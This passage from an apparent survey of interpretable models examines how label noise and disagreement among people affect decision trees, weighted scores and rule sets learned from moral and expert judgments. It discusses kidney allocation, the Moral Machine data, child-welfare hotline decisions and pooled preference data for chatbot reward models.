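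Rudin and colleagues see the variety as an opportunity because users can choose, from models of similar accuracy, one that is fair, easy to check or consistent with expert knowledge. They point to tools for browsing the whole set, including one that displays the 1,365 best sparse trees for the reoffending data. Choosing this way is sensible when the labels record facts such as loan defaults, but when they record people's priorities, users can pick the reasons they like best and still present the rule as the public's view. It is safer to look for what the models share. If every tree with nearly the same accuracy uses age, the labels support using it, but if only half of them do, the survey report should mention that.

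### Unstable questions and unstable end points

A tree's predictions can change for two reasons when the labels change. The proportion of yes labels in an end point may shift while the questions stay the same, or the program may choose different questions. Cavus (2026) measures the two effects separately in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*.

The first part, *leaf regret*, is the ordinary sampling variance of a proportion. If an end point contains *n* cases and the true chance of a yes is *p*, it equals

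$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

An end point with 100 cases and a 30 percent chance of a yes has a leaf regret of 0.0021, which corresponds to a typical shift of 4.6 percentage points. The second part, *structural regret*, is the variance of a person's predicted chance across trees grown from different versions of the data.

Cavus estimated structural regret and leaf regret on three datasets, two about credit and one about bank marketing. Cavus used a logistic regression to give each person a chance of a yes, drew 200 complete sets of labels from those chances, and grew a tree from each set. Structural regret was 7, 13 and 15 times as large as leaf regret on the three datasets. On the dataset with the ratio of 15, changes in the tree's questions typically moved a person's predicted chance by about four percentage points, and changes in the proportions in its leaves moved it by one. On the least stable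 dataset, the figures were ten and four points.

The ratios are probably a little high. Cavus calculates structural regret from the whole prediction of each refitted tree, so it also includes some of the variation within end points. Even if it included all of that variation, the variation due to structure would still be 6 to 14 times the variation within end points.

This kind of instability is worse for a readable tree because a new question at the top replaces the stated reasons for a prediction, whereas a shift from 70 to 74 percent doesn't change them. Larger end points reduce leaf regret, but Cavus found that they also made predictions less accurate, and they don't directly address the larger problem of changing questions. Cavus recommends pruning, stronger penalties on size or averaging many trees, but nobody can read several hundred averaged trees as one rule.

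The program could also withhold decisions about people whose predictions were unstable. On a German credit dataset, this raised the share of positive cases the tree identified from 92 to 100 percent among those it still decided. On several other datasets, the share fell towards zero because the most stable predictions were nearly all negative. Cavus regards that as a useful warning that the data don't support positive predictions, but it also means a stable prediction doesn't guarantee a good decision.

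### What flips do to a weighted score

A weighted score has no questions to swap, so random flips affect it more gently. Like other conflicts, they shrink the weights, which moves the predicted chances toward 50 percent, most of all for the clearest cases. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a true chance of 95 percent looks like 77 percent, and one of 60 percent looks like 56 percent. But every chance stays on its original side of 50 percent, so the verdicts don't change if there is enough data. Random errors in the features also act like a penalty on large weights when scores are fitted by least squares. Semenova and colleagues use this known result and prove that such errors make a larger share of the permitted weights near-optimal.

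One-sided errors are different. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) flipped only positive labels in five clinical datasets, as happens when doctors miss some cases of a disease but never diagnose it in healthy patients. If 40 percent of positives become negatives, a patient with a 70 percent chance of having the disease has only a 42 percent chance of a positive label. A model that ignores the flips will predict the disease only when the true chance exceeds 83 percent.

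In one dataset, about shock in hospital patients, logistic regression with no correction for the flips was wrong about 21 percent of patients when 5 percent of positive labels were flipped, and about 35 percent when 40 percent were flipped. A corrected version, which used the known flip rate to adjust the penalty for each kind of mistake, was wrong about 20 percent at both levels. So a pattern of flips is harmless on average if the researcher knows it exactly.

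The correction doesn't reveal which patients the model gets wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues define *regret* for an individual as a mismatch between whether the model appears to have made a mistake and whether it actually did. For a model that ignores noise, this mismatch occurs exactly when the person's label is wrong, because the analyst is checking the prediction against a false answer. Across a dataset, regret therefore equals the share of wrong labels, however good the model is. On a mortality dataset at the 40 percent flip rate, regret was 19.5 percent with or without the correction, although the correction cut the true error from 33 to 19 percent.

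Many more people are exposed to this risk than suffer from it. With 5 percent of positives flipped to negative, only 2 to 3 percent of labels were wrong, but 52 to 53 percent of patients were in what Nagaraj and colleagues call a "lottery of mistakes". Any patient with a negative label could be a missed case, because the labels don't distinguish the roughly half of patients who really were negative from the few positives that were flipped. Since only positives were flipped, the figure of over half is the share of patients with negative labels. It shows how many patients face uncertainty but not the size of their risk, which was about 5 percent for most of them.

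Nagaraj and colleagues find the people most at risk of a wrong prediction by generating many plausible clean versions of the data, fitting a model to each, and counting how often each person's prediction is wrong. On the shock data with 20 percent of positive labels flipped, leaving the 40 percent of cases with the highest counts undecided gave an error rate on the rest that was 6.6 percentage points lower than leaving out the cases where the model's predicted probability was least certain.

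This method needs a correct description of the noise. In a kidney survey, repeating questions could provide one for respondents' wavering but not for disagreement between them, because the error rate for disagreement depends on the chosen target. The lottery does carry over, and the patients the rule will decide about bear the risk. A patient near the boundary may receive or be denied a kidney because of which respondents happened to make mistakes.

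### How far accuracy falls

Small trees with a fixed number of questions lose little accuracy when labels are flipped at random. *Optimal Hypersurface Decision Trees* (He, 2025) compared several tree-learning programs on 50 artificial datasets for each noise level. Some choose one question at a time, as most programs do, and others search for the tree that best fits the training data. The table shows the average percentage of new cases each program got right.

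| Kind of tree | 5% flipped | 15% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, chosen one question at a time | 87.2 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Four questions, chosen one at a time | 91.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 |
| Best-fitting tree with two levels | 89.9 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| Best-fitting tree with two questions about weighted sums | 97.2 | 97.1 | 95.7 |

Raising the noise from 5 to 25 percent lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points, with more than half of each drop coming between 20 and 25 percent. Searching for the best fit didn't make the trees more vulnerable to noise, although a thorough search might be expected to find more accidental patterns. The last kind of tree did best partly because the simulated data followed rules of that form, and its questions are harder to read. Results also varied more between datasets as noise rose. For the best-fitting two-level trees, the standard deviation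 grew from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so some losses were much larger than the average. Because He fixed the size of the trees, the experiment doesn't test whether noise would have led an analyst to choose smaller ones.

Near-equal trees can also help choose which cases to ask about while the survey is still running. In *REALITrees*, Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026) list all the near-equal trees after each new label, give the better-fitting ones more weight, and ask next about the case on which the weighted trees disagree most. They compared this with the usual method, which uses disagreement within a random forest, on artificial data with 20 yes/no features, only two of which mattered. They flipped between 5 and 45 percent of the labels. The new method's advantage grew as noise increased. With 25 percent of labels flipped, the new method reached its final accuracy nearly 100 questions sooner.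 At 45 percent, all the methods did about equally well because almost no signal remained.

Nguyen and colleagues designed these data to be hard for random forests, which often overlook two useful features among 20. When the true rule was a weighted score instead of a tree, every method based on disagreement among trees did worse than choosing questions at random. That fits the earlier finding that adaptive surveys lose most of their benefit when the program fits the wrong kind of model. On 20 real datasets without added noise, the new method typically needed less than half as many labels as random choice to reach most of its final accuracy.

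Rule sets can suffer much more. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) used 12,000 labeled requests to learn if-then rules about who may open which document. The full policy is public, so the right answer to every request was known. The paper scored the rules' permit decisions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of permits that were correct with the share of proper permits the rules found. On the requests the rules covered, F1 was 0.93 with clean labels and 0.62 with 25 percent noise.

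The policy grants only 5.5 percent of requests, which explains much of this. If a quarter of all labels flip, the refusals wrongly labeled "permit" far outnumber the real permits, and about 85 percent of "permit" labels are false. A survey in which people nearly always give the same verdict would have the same weakness, because even a modest overall error rate can produce more false instances of the rare verdict than true ones.

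Noise can also make rule learners reject correct rules. A program that tolerates some conflict usually keeps a rule only if a minimum share of the matching labels agree with it. With 15 percent random noise, a correct rule agrees with only about 85 percent of labels. If the minimum is 90 percent, a correct rule that covers 36 cases has a 19 percent chance of passing. With 200 cases the chance is 2.5 percent, and with 1,000 it is two in a million. Collecting more labels therefore makes the program discard more correct rules, and the ones it keeps are mostly those with the fewest matching labels. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati conclude that the minimum must be lower than one minus the noise rate.

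With a suitable minimum, readable rules made fewer wrong permits and fewer wrong refusals at moderate noise (2 to 15 percent) than boosted trees trained on the same labels, because each rule averages over many cases. This result held for one policy and one configuration of the boosted trees, but not for a second policy.

### Errors with a pattern

Khan and Misri (2026) compared random and patterned errors at the same rate in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Their model is a neural network that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. It learned from 2,818 examples and got 86.9 percent of 1,065 new ones right. In some runs, they replaced correct labels with random wrong options. In another, they always used the wrong option that the model most easily confused with the correct one.

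| Wrong labels | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10%, random option | 0.2 |
| 20%, random option | 3.4 |
| 40%, random option | 8.7 |
| 20%, easily confused option | 7.4 |

At a 20 percent error rate, patterned errors thus did more than twice as much damage as random ones, and nearly as much as random errors at 40 percent. Part of the reason may be that 20 percent patterned errors and 40 percent random errors leave the correct option ahead by similar margins. For example, some questions had 12 options. With 40 percent random errors, the correct option gets 60 percent of the labels and each wrong one gets under 4 percent, a lead of about 56 points. With 20 percent patterned errors, the correct option gets 80 percent and a single wrong option gets 20, a lead of 60 points.

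Each figure comes from a single run on labels written by a language model rather than by people. Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test examples, which may exaggerate the damage. They also didn't test a fixed replacement chosen at random, so they can't tell whether the harm comes from errors concentrating on one option or from that option being plausible. Real errors do seem to favor the easily confused option. When a second language model labeled the test examples, it rejected 3.5 percent of the original labels, and it chose the easily confused option in about half of its disagreements over named options.

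A kidney comparison has only one wrong answer, so errors can cluster in particular scenarios or people but not on a particular option. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested both kinds of clustering with 400 rules known to be correct. Each kind of noise had a nominal rate of 15 percent, and rules needed 90 percent agreement. About 7 percent of the rules survived random flips, and 16 percent survived when the flip rate depended on the features of the request. When flips came in blocks, as they would if some users' records were bad and others' were good, 30 percent survived.

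Patterned errors seem less harmful than random flips in this test because they leave some requests untouched, and the rules for those requests keep their support. But average agreement varied more than six times as much from run to run with blocks as with random flips. In the most concentrated version, where every flip fell within a few large blocks, 73 percent of the correct rules survived. Patterned errors can therefore do more or less damage than random flips, depending on where they fall and what the experimenter measures.

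### Random flips and real disagreement

Randomly flipping labels imitates slips fairly well. But slips seemed to be rare in the kidney study, and so few would hardly change the trees and scores described here.

Flipping labels uniformly at random imitates wavering less well, because people waver mainly on close calls. The experiments on tree depth and on the number of near-equal trees used only uniform flips. Semenova and colleagues proved the first step of their argument for errors near the boundary but did not test the later steps with such errors. If the same number of errors are concentrated near the boundary, a tree's broad outline should be more reliable than these experiments suggest, and its exact cutoffs less reliable. A reader could then trust that waiting time matters after several years, but not that it starts to matter at exactly five years.

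Random flips imitate disagreement poorly, because people with different priorities depart from the target in the same scenarios every time. The block noise in the access-rule experiment is the closest of these conditions to a survey, because one person's departures are correlated. If its results carry over to surveys, pooled rules will vary much more with who takes part than you would expect from a random-flip test at the same error rate.

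Disagreement between people should push validation towards shorter trees just as random flips do, because a rule's variance depends only on how often the rule conflicts with the labels. Removing branches loses little when labels are flipped at random, since those branches mostly fit random errors, but when people disagree, one of the removed branches may be the only part of the rule that reflects a minority's priorities. Held-out labels from the same people can't show which of these happened, because the short tree may score equally well in both cases.

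A closer test would leave out whole respondents instead of flipping labels. The researcher would drop a random tenth of them, refit the tree and record which questions remain in it, then repeat this many times. The training data in these experiments couldn't be used for this test because they contain one label per case and no record of different people's priorities.

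## Models fitted to real moral and expert judgments: one rule for all or one per person

When the data record who gave each label, a researcher can compare one pooled rule with a separate rule for each person. Researchers have tried both, and several models in between, on judgments about car accidents, kidney patients and children at risk.

### A vote among 1.3 million models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate weighted score for each of 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. The visitors had made about 18 million comparisons, or 14 each on average. In each comparison, the visitor chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes would kill. Each outcome had 23 features, including whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of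 each of 20 kinds of character, such as pregnant women, doctors and dogs.

The model is a close relative of Bradley-Terry. If a voter has a list of weights *β*, the chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *z* is

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x - z)\big)$$

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. The program finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. It then averages all 1.3 million lists of weights into one. In an emergency, the car gives each possible outcome a score with the averaged weights and picks the highest. The averaging happens in advance because a car has no time to consult a million models.

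Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest score would win or tie for first place under almost any standard voting rule. Borda and Copeland, which chose different winners in the earlier example of 100 people, always agree here, but this is because of the averaging. The averaged model describes a population in which everybody wavers around the same weights, so it cannot represent a lasting split between 55 people and 45 others.

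Averaging weights can also reverse the result of a vote. Suppose two outcomes differ by one unit of a single feature, to which one voter gives a weight of 3 and two voters give −1. The average weight is 0.33, so the averaged model predicts that voters will choose the outcome with more of the feature 63 percent of the time. The three voters' own models predict 99.9, 16 and 16 percent, or 44 percent on average, so that outcome would lose a vote. A large weight means that a voter chooses according to the feature almost every time, and averaging gives such voters extra influence.

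On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model usually chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. The average is therefore a good substitute for the vote, but these figures don't measure how well the individual models predict people's answers.

Those models may be unreliable because, with 14 answers and 23 weights, many different lists of weights will usually fit everything a voter said. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters with ten features each and found that the learned models picked the right winner out of five options 84 percent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92 percent with 100. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out in the average, which is reasonable for random errors but not for errors that many voters share.

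They also describe a smaller system for deciding where 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, sends donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their personal models predicted their choices in roughly 90 percent of comparisons.

The Moral Machine system starts with one rule per person and averages them into one rule for everybody. Averaging makes the system readable, since a person can inspect one list of 23 weights but not 1.3 million lists.

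### Borrowing from other respondents

A program can also use the group's answers to improve each person's model without merging the models. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that people's weights follow a bell-shaped distribution around a group average. The program estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together. Someone who has answered few questions gets weights close to the group average, and as they answer more, their weights depend more on their own answers.

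The textbook case with a single weight shows why this helps. Suppose people's true weights have a variance of *τ*² around the group average, and *n* answers from one person estimate that person's weight with an error variance of *s*²/*n*. The best estimate is then

$$\frac{\tau^2 \times \text{own estimate} + (s^2/n) \times \text{group average}}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

If *τ*² is 1 and *s*² is 16, the expected squared errors are as follows, assuming the program knows the group average exactly:

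| Answers per person | Person's own answers only | Group average only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

When each person gives eight answers, using the group average for everybody is better than fitting each person separately, but with 32 answers it is worse. Combining the two is better than either alone at every number of answers. The combination gives the person's own estimate one third of the weight at eight answers and two thirds at 32.

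Kim and colleagues' model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who strongly favor infants also tend to favor pregnant women, a person's answer about an infant helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman. To reduce the number of weights, the researchers replaced the 20 characters with more general features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor".

They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 Moral Machine visitors, trained the models on each person's first eight answers and tested them on the next five. They compared the hierarchical model with a pooled model and with separate personal models. The separate models did not improve as the sample grew, because each learned from only one person's answers. The pooled and hierarchical models did improve, and the hierarchical model predicted better than a pooled model with the same features. Replacing characters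 with general features also improved the pooled model, so part of the benefit came from having fewer weights to learn.

A prediction near 50 percent could mean that the model has little information about a person or that the person finds the choice hard. Response times help distinguish these cases. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a nearly even chance, so at least some of these predictions reflect real difficulty. They suggest also using response times in training, because a quick answer may indicate a large difference between the options.

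The bell curve suits people who share priorities but differ in how strongly they hold them, and is less suited to opposing camps. If half of a group has a weight of 2 on some feature and the other half has −2, the group average is zero. The model then pulls its estimates for people who have answered few questions towards zero, even though nobody in the group has that weight.

### Voters who would rather toss a coin

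A *mixture model* accounts for camps by assuming a few types of voter, each with its own rule. *Indecision Modeling* first examined what happens when people can decline to choose, then tested mixture models on choices about who should receive a kidney.

In its first experiment, 62 people judged 15 pairs of patients and could answer "flip a coin", while 60 others had to pick a patient. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent. Researchers often discard such answers or count each as half a vote for each patient. In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83 percent of the votes. In the first group, that share is 89 percent if the coin answers are discarded and 77 percent if they are split. Neither method reproduces the forced choices, so undecided people don't simply pick at random when they have to choose.

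In one comparison, two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose between them overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when a coin flip was allowed, most people chose that instead. A rule learned from the forced choices would treat one extra drink a week as a reason to refuse someone a kidney, although most people apparently considered the difference too trivial to decide who got it.

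A second experiment had 132 people with the coin option and 132 without it. Each judged 40 pairs of patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers fitted several models to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 20. The models differed in what makes a person undecided:

- the two patients' scores are close;
- both patients seem deserving;
- neither patient seems deserving enough;
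- each patient is better in some respect;
- the scores are very far apart, which the researchers included for completeness.

No single model predicted best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the "close scores" model predicted best for 29 and the "both deserving" model for 22. An ordinary weighted score with a fixed tendency to choose the coin predicted best for only five. So people seem to differ in what makes them undecided as well as in their weights.

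A small neural network predicted best for 30 people but did badly for many others. For the median person, it gave an average probability of 96 percent to the answers it had trained on and only 32 percent to new ones, slightly less than guessing among three answers would give. The "close scores" model gave 43 percent to new answers. (These are geometric means, which penalize confident mistakes.)

The researchers then fitted models to groups. In one test they trained on half the answers of 20 people and predicted the other half. In another they trained on half the answers of 100 people and predicted answers from everyone, including people outside the training group. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the answers people chose.

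| Model | 20 people, coin allowed | 20 people, forced choice | 100 people, coin allowed | 100 people, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, undecided when scores are close | 41% | 62% | 42% | 59% |
| Two types of voter | 42% | 63% | 41% | 59% |
| One rule per person, picked at random | 41% | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Neural network | 21% | 43% | 46% | 60% |

A model with two types of voter predicted hardly better than a single rule. The participants mostly agreed about the direction of each feature, favoring patients who were younger, drank less and had more dependents, so there were no sharply opposed groups to separate. Personal rules did slightly worse than the single rule, but the test couldn't show their main advantage, because the program had to predict the next answer from an unnamed member of the group and so couldn't use that person's own rule. The neural network went from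 worst to best or nearly best as the training group grew from 20 to 100 people, which suggests that the right model depends as much on the amount of data as on how people think.

### Following the steps a person takes

Personal models can also differ in how they treat each feature. In the interviews about kidney decisions, some people ignored small differences or cared only whether a patient had any dependents. A weighted score cannot represent this, because each extra year or dependent adds the same amount.

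Cousins and colleagues therefore divide a decision into two stages. In the first stage, an *editing rule* for each feature turns its value into a number of points. In the second, a fixed comparison rule adds up the points and compares the patients:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two patients' features, *h* is the editing rule for a feature, and *σ* turns the difference into a probability, as in Bradley-Terry. If every *h* is a straight line, the model is an ordinary weighted score. If *h* for waiting time is 0 up to five years and 1 afterwards, all that matters about waiting time is whether it exceeds five years. One feature can also determine the editing rules for the others. For example, years of life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

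Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about consistent choice. Swapping the order of the patients must not affect the decision. The probability of choosing A over C must follow from the probabilities for A against B and B against C. When two features change, their joint effect must follow from the effect of each change alone, unless a conditioning feature is involved. They acknowledge that real choices sometimes violate such assumptions, so the model may be a better description of how people would like to decide than of how they actually decide.

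They tested the model on 55 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' two kidney experiments, who gave 300 to 400 answers each on average. They fitted a separate model to each person, training it on a random 70 percent of that person's answers, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five judges who followed strategies from the interviews. The table shows the average percentage of new choices that each kind of model predicted correctly.

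| Model, fitted to each person | First experiment (15 people) | Second experiment (40 people) | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Weighted score (logistic regression) | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |

The readable two-stage model was at least as accurate as the black boxes, but on real people it was hardly more accurate than a weighted score. Its advantage is that a reader can learn more from it. For the participant whose choices a weighted score predicted 76 percent of the time and a tree 70 percent, the two-stage model predicted 78 percent. It also showed that having one dependent instead of none mattered much more to this person than having two instead of one.

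The simulated judges test such explanations better because their real strategies are known. One judge gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, and a point to each patient for having any dependents and for having waited more than six years, with random error added. The two-stage model found the jumps for dependents and waiting time, which the weighted score and the tree did not clearly show. It predicted 76 percent of choices, compared with 74 percent for the weighted score and 68 percent for the tree. Nobody can check an editing rule this way with real people, and Cousins and colleagues say that the explanations still need testing with users.

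Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person because people use different shortcuts, which a pooled model would average together. If half the respondents start counting waiting time after five years and half after ten, a pooled editing rule would rise by half a step at each point, which doesn't match how any of them decide. But they did not fit a pooled model for comparison, so their results don't show how much accuracy pooling would lose.

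### A gap of two percentage points

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, compared personal models with a single model for everyone. Nine participants judged the same 50 Moral Machine dilemmas. The researchers trained neural networks on 30 answers per person and tested them on the other 20. Personal models predicted 79 percent of answers correctly (95 percent confidence interval 74 to 84), and the single model predicted 77 percent (75 to 78).

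Two percentage points is only about four of the 180 test answers, so the study can't show that personal models are better. It doesn't show that people agree either, because each personal model learned from 30 labels and the collective model learned from 270. The personal models may have gained as much from fitting the individual as they lost from having less data. If so, more questions per person would make them more accurate than the collective model.

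The participants' level of agreement supports this reading. Blair and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If participants chose each action about equally often, two of them would agree on about 73 percent of dilemmas. A rule that always gave the majority's answer would then match between 78 and 86 percent of the nine people's answers, depending on how the disagreements were spread. The collective model was already close to that limit. A personal model is limited only by how often the person contradicts themselves.

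When the networks had to learn from pictures of the dilemmas instead of a list of 26 numbers, the personal models for the same participants fell to 67 percent, while the collective model stayed at 77 percent. Learning from pictures requires more data, and the collective model had more because it pooled all the participants' judgments.

Personal models did better in Blair and colleagues' other experiment, in which 21 people watched a simulated farm worker pick apples and collect garbage, and said whether it behaved respectfully towards its neighbors. Personal models had a balanced accuracy of 59 percent, compared with 48 percent for the collective model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two verdicts, so always giving the same verdict scores 50 percent. The participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set.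 One person considered only whether the worker stayed on its own land, while others considered seven features.

Blair and colleagues conclude that differences about respect are real and will not average out with more data. The disagreement is clear, but the collective model may have failed for another reason. Its 630 training labels came from at most 50 different scenes, very few for a network that has to learn from a map of every step.

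Asking participants for their reasons helped in this experiment. A language model reached 68 percent after reading each participant's explanations of a few scenes and their replies to follow-up questions. On the car dilemmas, the same method reached 65 percent, while the personal networks reached 79 percent. Explanations seem most useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance which features people will care about.

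### How accurate could any model be?

Random errors in the test answers lower the measured accuracy of these models too. If 5 percent of a person's recorded answers depart at random from their real rule, a model with a measured accuracy of 90 percent matches that rule 94 percent of the time. If 10 percent of the answers depart from the rule, the same measured accuracy means the model always matches it. In surveys that repeated questions, people changed their answers at roughly these rates on some kidney pairs. The 90 percent in Cousins and colleagues' table may therefore be close to the best possible result, and the near tie between the two-stage model and the weighted score may partly reflect this ceiling. Comparing models on pairs that each person has answered several times would reduce this problem, since the person's more frequent choice is a more reliable test label.

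Having few answers per person is a more serious problem for the Moral Machine studies. Kim and colleagues had five test answers from each person, so they could compare methods across a sample but could not tell whether any one person's model was good. A personal model also scores higher when it reproduces the person's habits, including ones the person might reject on reflection, such as deciding a hard case by the feature that is easiest to judge.

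The moral dilemmas are also imaginary. Someone who picks a patient in six seconds on a website bears no responsibility for the result and meets neither patient. The food charity's survey comes closer to a real decision, because its voters knew the organizations involved and their answers were meant to guide actual deliveries. But a model that predicts their survey answers 90 percent of the time might predict their behavior less accurately.

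### Experts who never judge the same case

Records of real decisions avoid the problem of imaginary cases, but they usually contain only one expert's verdict per case, so they don't show whether other experts would have agreed. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose a way to estimate where they would have.

The data come from a child abuse and neglect hotline, where call workers decide whether each report needs an investigation. Existing software predicts whether a court or agency will later remove the child from the home, but removal is an incomplete measure of risk because some children in danger can be helped without leaving their families. And if workers never investigate a certain kind of report, the records cannot show what an investigation would have found.

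The method begins with a model that predicts the workers' decisions. Suppose it predicts that workers will investigate reports with certain features at least 95 percent of the time, and its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If reports reach workers at random, different workers must be making the same decision on such reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat only these confident predictions as evidence, because an uncertain prediction could mean either that experts disagree or that the model is poor.

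However, reports don't reach workers at random. If one person handles most weekend calls, a confident prediction about weekend calls may reflect only that person's habits. The program therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate the change from derivatives without refitting the model. If no single worker has much influence on a confident prediction, the program infers that the experts agree and uses their decision as the training label for that case. For all other cases, it uses the recorded outcome.

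De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers recognized some high-risk reports that a model trained on removals did not fully capture. Their method significantly improved precision on those reports, meaning that a larger share of the cases it flagged belonged to that group.

The inference is weaker when the model's features are incomplete. For example, 95 percent agreement on a group of reports could mean that workers all agree on 90 percent of them and split evenly on the other 10 percent because of something the records omit. Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend comparing decisions across demographic groups to look for warning signs, but acknowledge that the data alone cannot show whether the experts are right.

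For moral surveys, the most useful part is the estimate of agreement, which could show where people agree even if every respondent judged different scenarios. But where people disagree, there is no recorded outcome to use in place of their judgments, so the researcher still has to choose a target.

### Combining reasons instead of verdicts

In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) kept the disputed cases and tried to settle them by combining people's reasons. They used 600 contentious posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, excuse the poster, blame everybody or blame nobody. The forum's official verdict is the one in the comment with the most net upvotes.

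A language model, GPT-5.1, read each comment and answered four yes/no questions: did the poster cause harm, was it intentional, did the poster show empathy, and did the poster apologize? It also rated the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities. These ratings set the comment's weight:

$$\text{weight on harm and intent} = (\text{justification} + \text{deliberation}) \times \text{lack of bias}$$

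$$\text{weight on empathy and apology} = (\text{principle} + \text{fairness}) \times \text{lack of bias}$$

The weights range from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can outweigh 24 of the worst. A program called Z3 then looked for the answers to the four questions that contradicted the least total weight of comments. A fixed rule turned those answers into a verdict:

- No harm: excuse the poster.
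- Intentional harm: blame the poster.
- Accidental harm, with empathy or an apology: blame nobody.
- Accidental harm, with neither: blame everybody.

Munir and colleagues take a weighted vote on reasons, then apply a short decision rule that they wrote themselves. They present this as a search for logical consistency, but they add no constraints that link the four questions, so the optimal solution takes the side with more weight on each question separately.

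It therefore has the problem described earlier with taking a majority on each reason. Suppose three comments have equal weight. The first describes intentional harm, which implies blaming the poster. The second describes accidental harm followed by an apology, which implies blaming nobody. The third describes a deliberate act that harmed no one, which implies excusing the poster. Two of the three describe harm and two describe intent, so the program assigns blame to the poster, although only one comment supports that verdict.

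The program's verdict differed from the forum's in 372 of the 600 posts, or 62 percent. In most of these cases, the program blamed a poster whom the forum had excused. Munir and colleagues explain the differences by saying that posters tend to leave out unflattering details, which careful commenters notice, and that early upvotes can encourage others to join the popular side.

The 62 percent does not measure how often better reasoning overturns a majority. It comes from a comparison with the single most popular comment, which may not match most of the comments. The program also combines all comments, gives them unequal weights, votes on reasons and applies a new rule, and any of these steps could change the verdict. The rule may explain some of the strictness. It has no question about whether intentional harm was justified, so a poster who hurts someone's feelings by reasonably refusing a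 request will get the blame unless the language model considers justification when judging harm. Running the program with equal weights, or applying the rule to each comment and counting the verdicts, would help separate these causes.

Munir and colleagues checked their results with people. Reviewers accepted the language model's reading of 81 percent of 400 comments, and they agreed with the program's final verdict on 86 percent of 50 contentious posts. If the program changed the forum's verdict on these posts at its usual rate of 62 percent, the reviewers could have agreed with the forum on at most 26 of the 50, which gives the program some support. But the reviewers were few and similar to one another. They did not see the forum's label, but they may have seen the program's verdict before judging it, which would make agreement more likely.

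### Choosing whose labels count

The Reddit program gives more influence to comments that a language model rates highly. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the user choose whose judgments count. Its model learns to predict how each labeler would judge a new case. The user then specifies a jury, for example four transplant patients, four doctors and four members of the public. The model picks labelers who fit that description, predicts their verdicts and reports the jury's decision.

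The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose a patient is young, has no dependents and has not waited long. People like Dana would move this patient up the list, and people like Eli and Farah would not. A jury with four of each would refuse by eight votes to four, but a jury with seven people like Dana would agree by seven to five. With pooled labels, the mix of people depends on who happened to answer the survey, and nobody has to state or defend that choice.

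Munir and colleagues object that jury learning only counts predicted votes and doesn't ensure that the result is consistent or ethically sound. Jury learning also relies on a good model of each juror, which is hard to obtain from 14 answers. Members of a small group may have supplied few labels, so the program may predict their verdicts least accurately even when the user gives them half the seats. The user can read the jury's composition and vote count, but the models that predict each juror's verdict may not be readable. To explain why a particular juror would refuse a patient, the program would need something like Cousins and colleagues' editing rules for that juror.

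## Preference data for language models: readable models of pooled choices

Chatbot developers also learn from pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads a request and two answers, then chooses the better one. The developer fits a *reward model*, usually a language model altered to output a single score, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula is Bradley-Terry, as in the comparisons of kidney patients. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. Most developers pool the annotators' choices or keep only the majority choice for each pair. The reward model also has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them whose priorities prevailed when annotators disagreed.

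### Why annotators split

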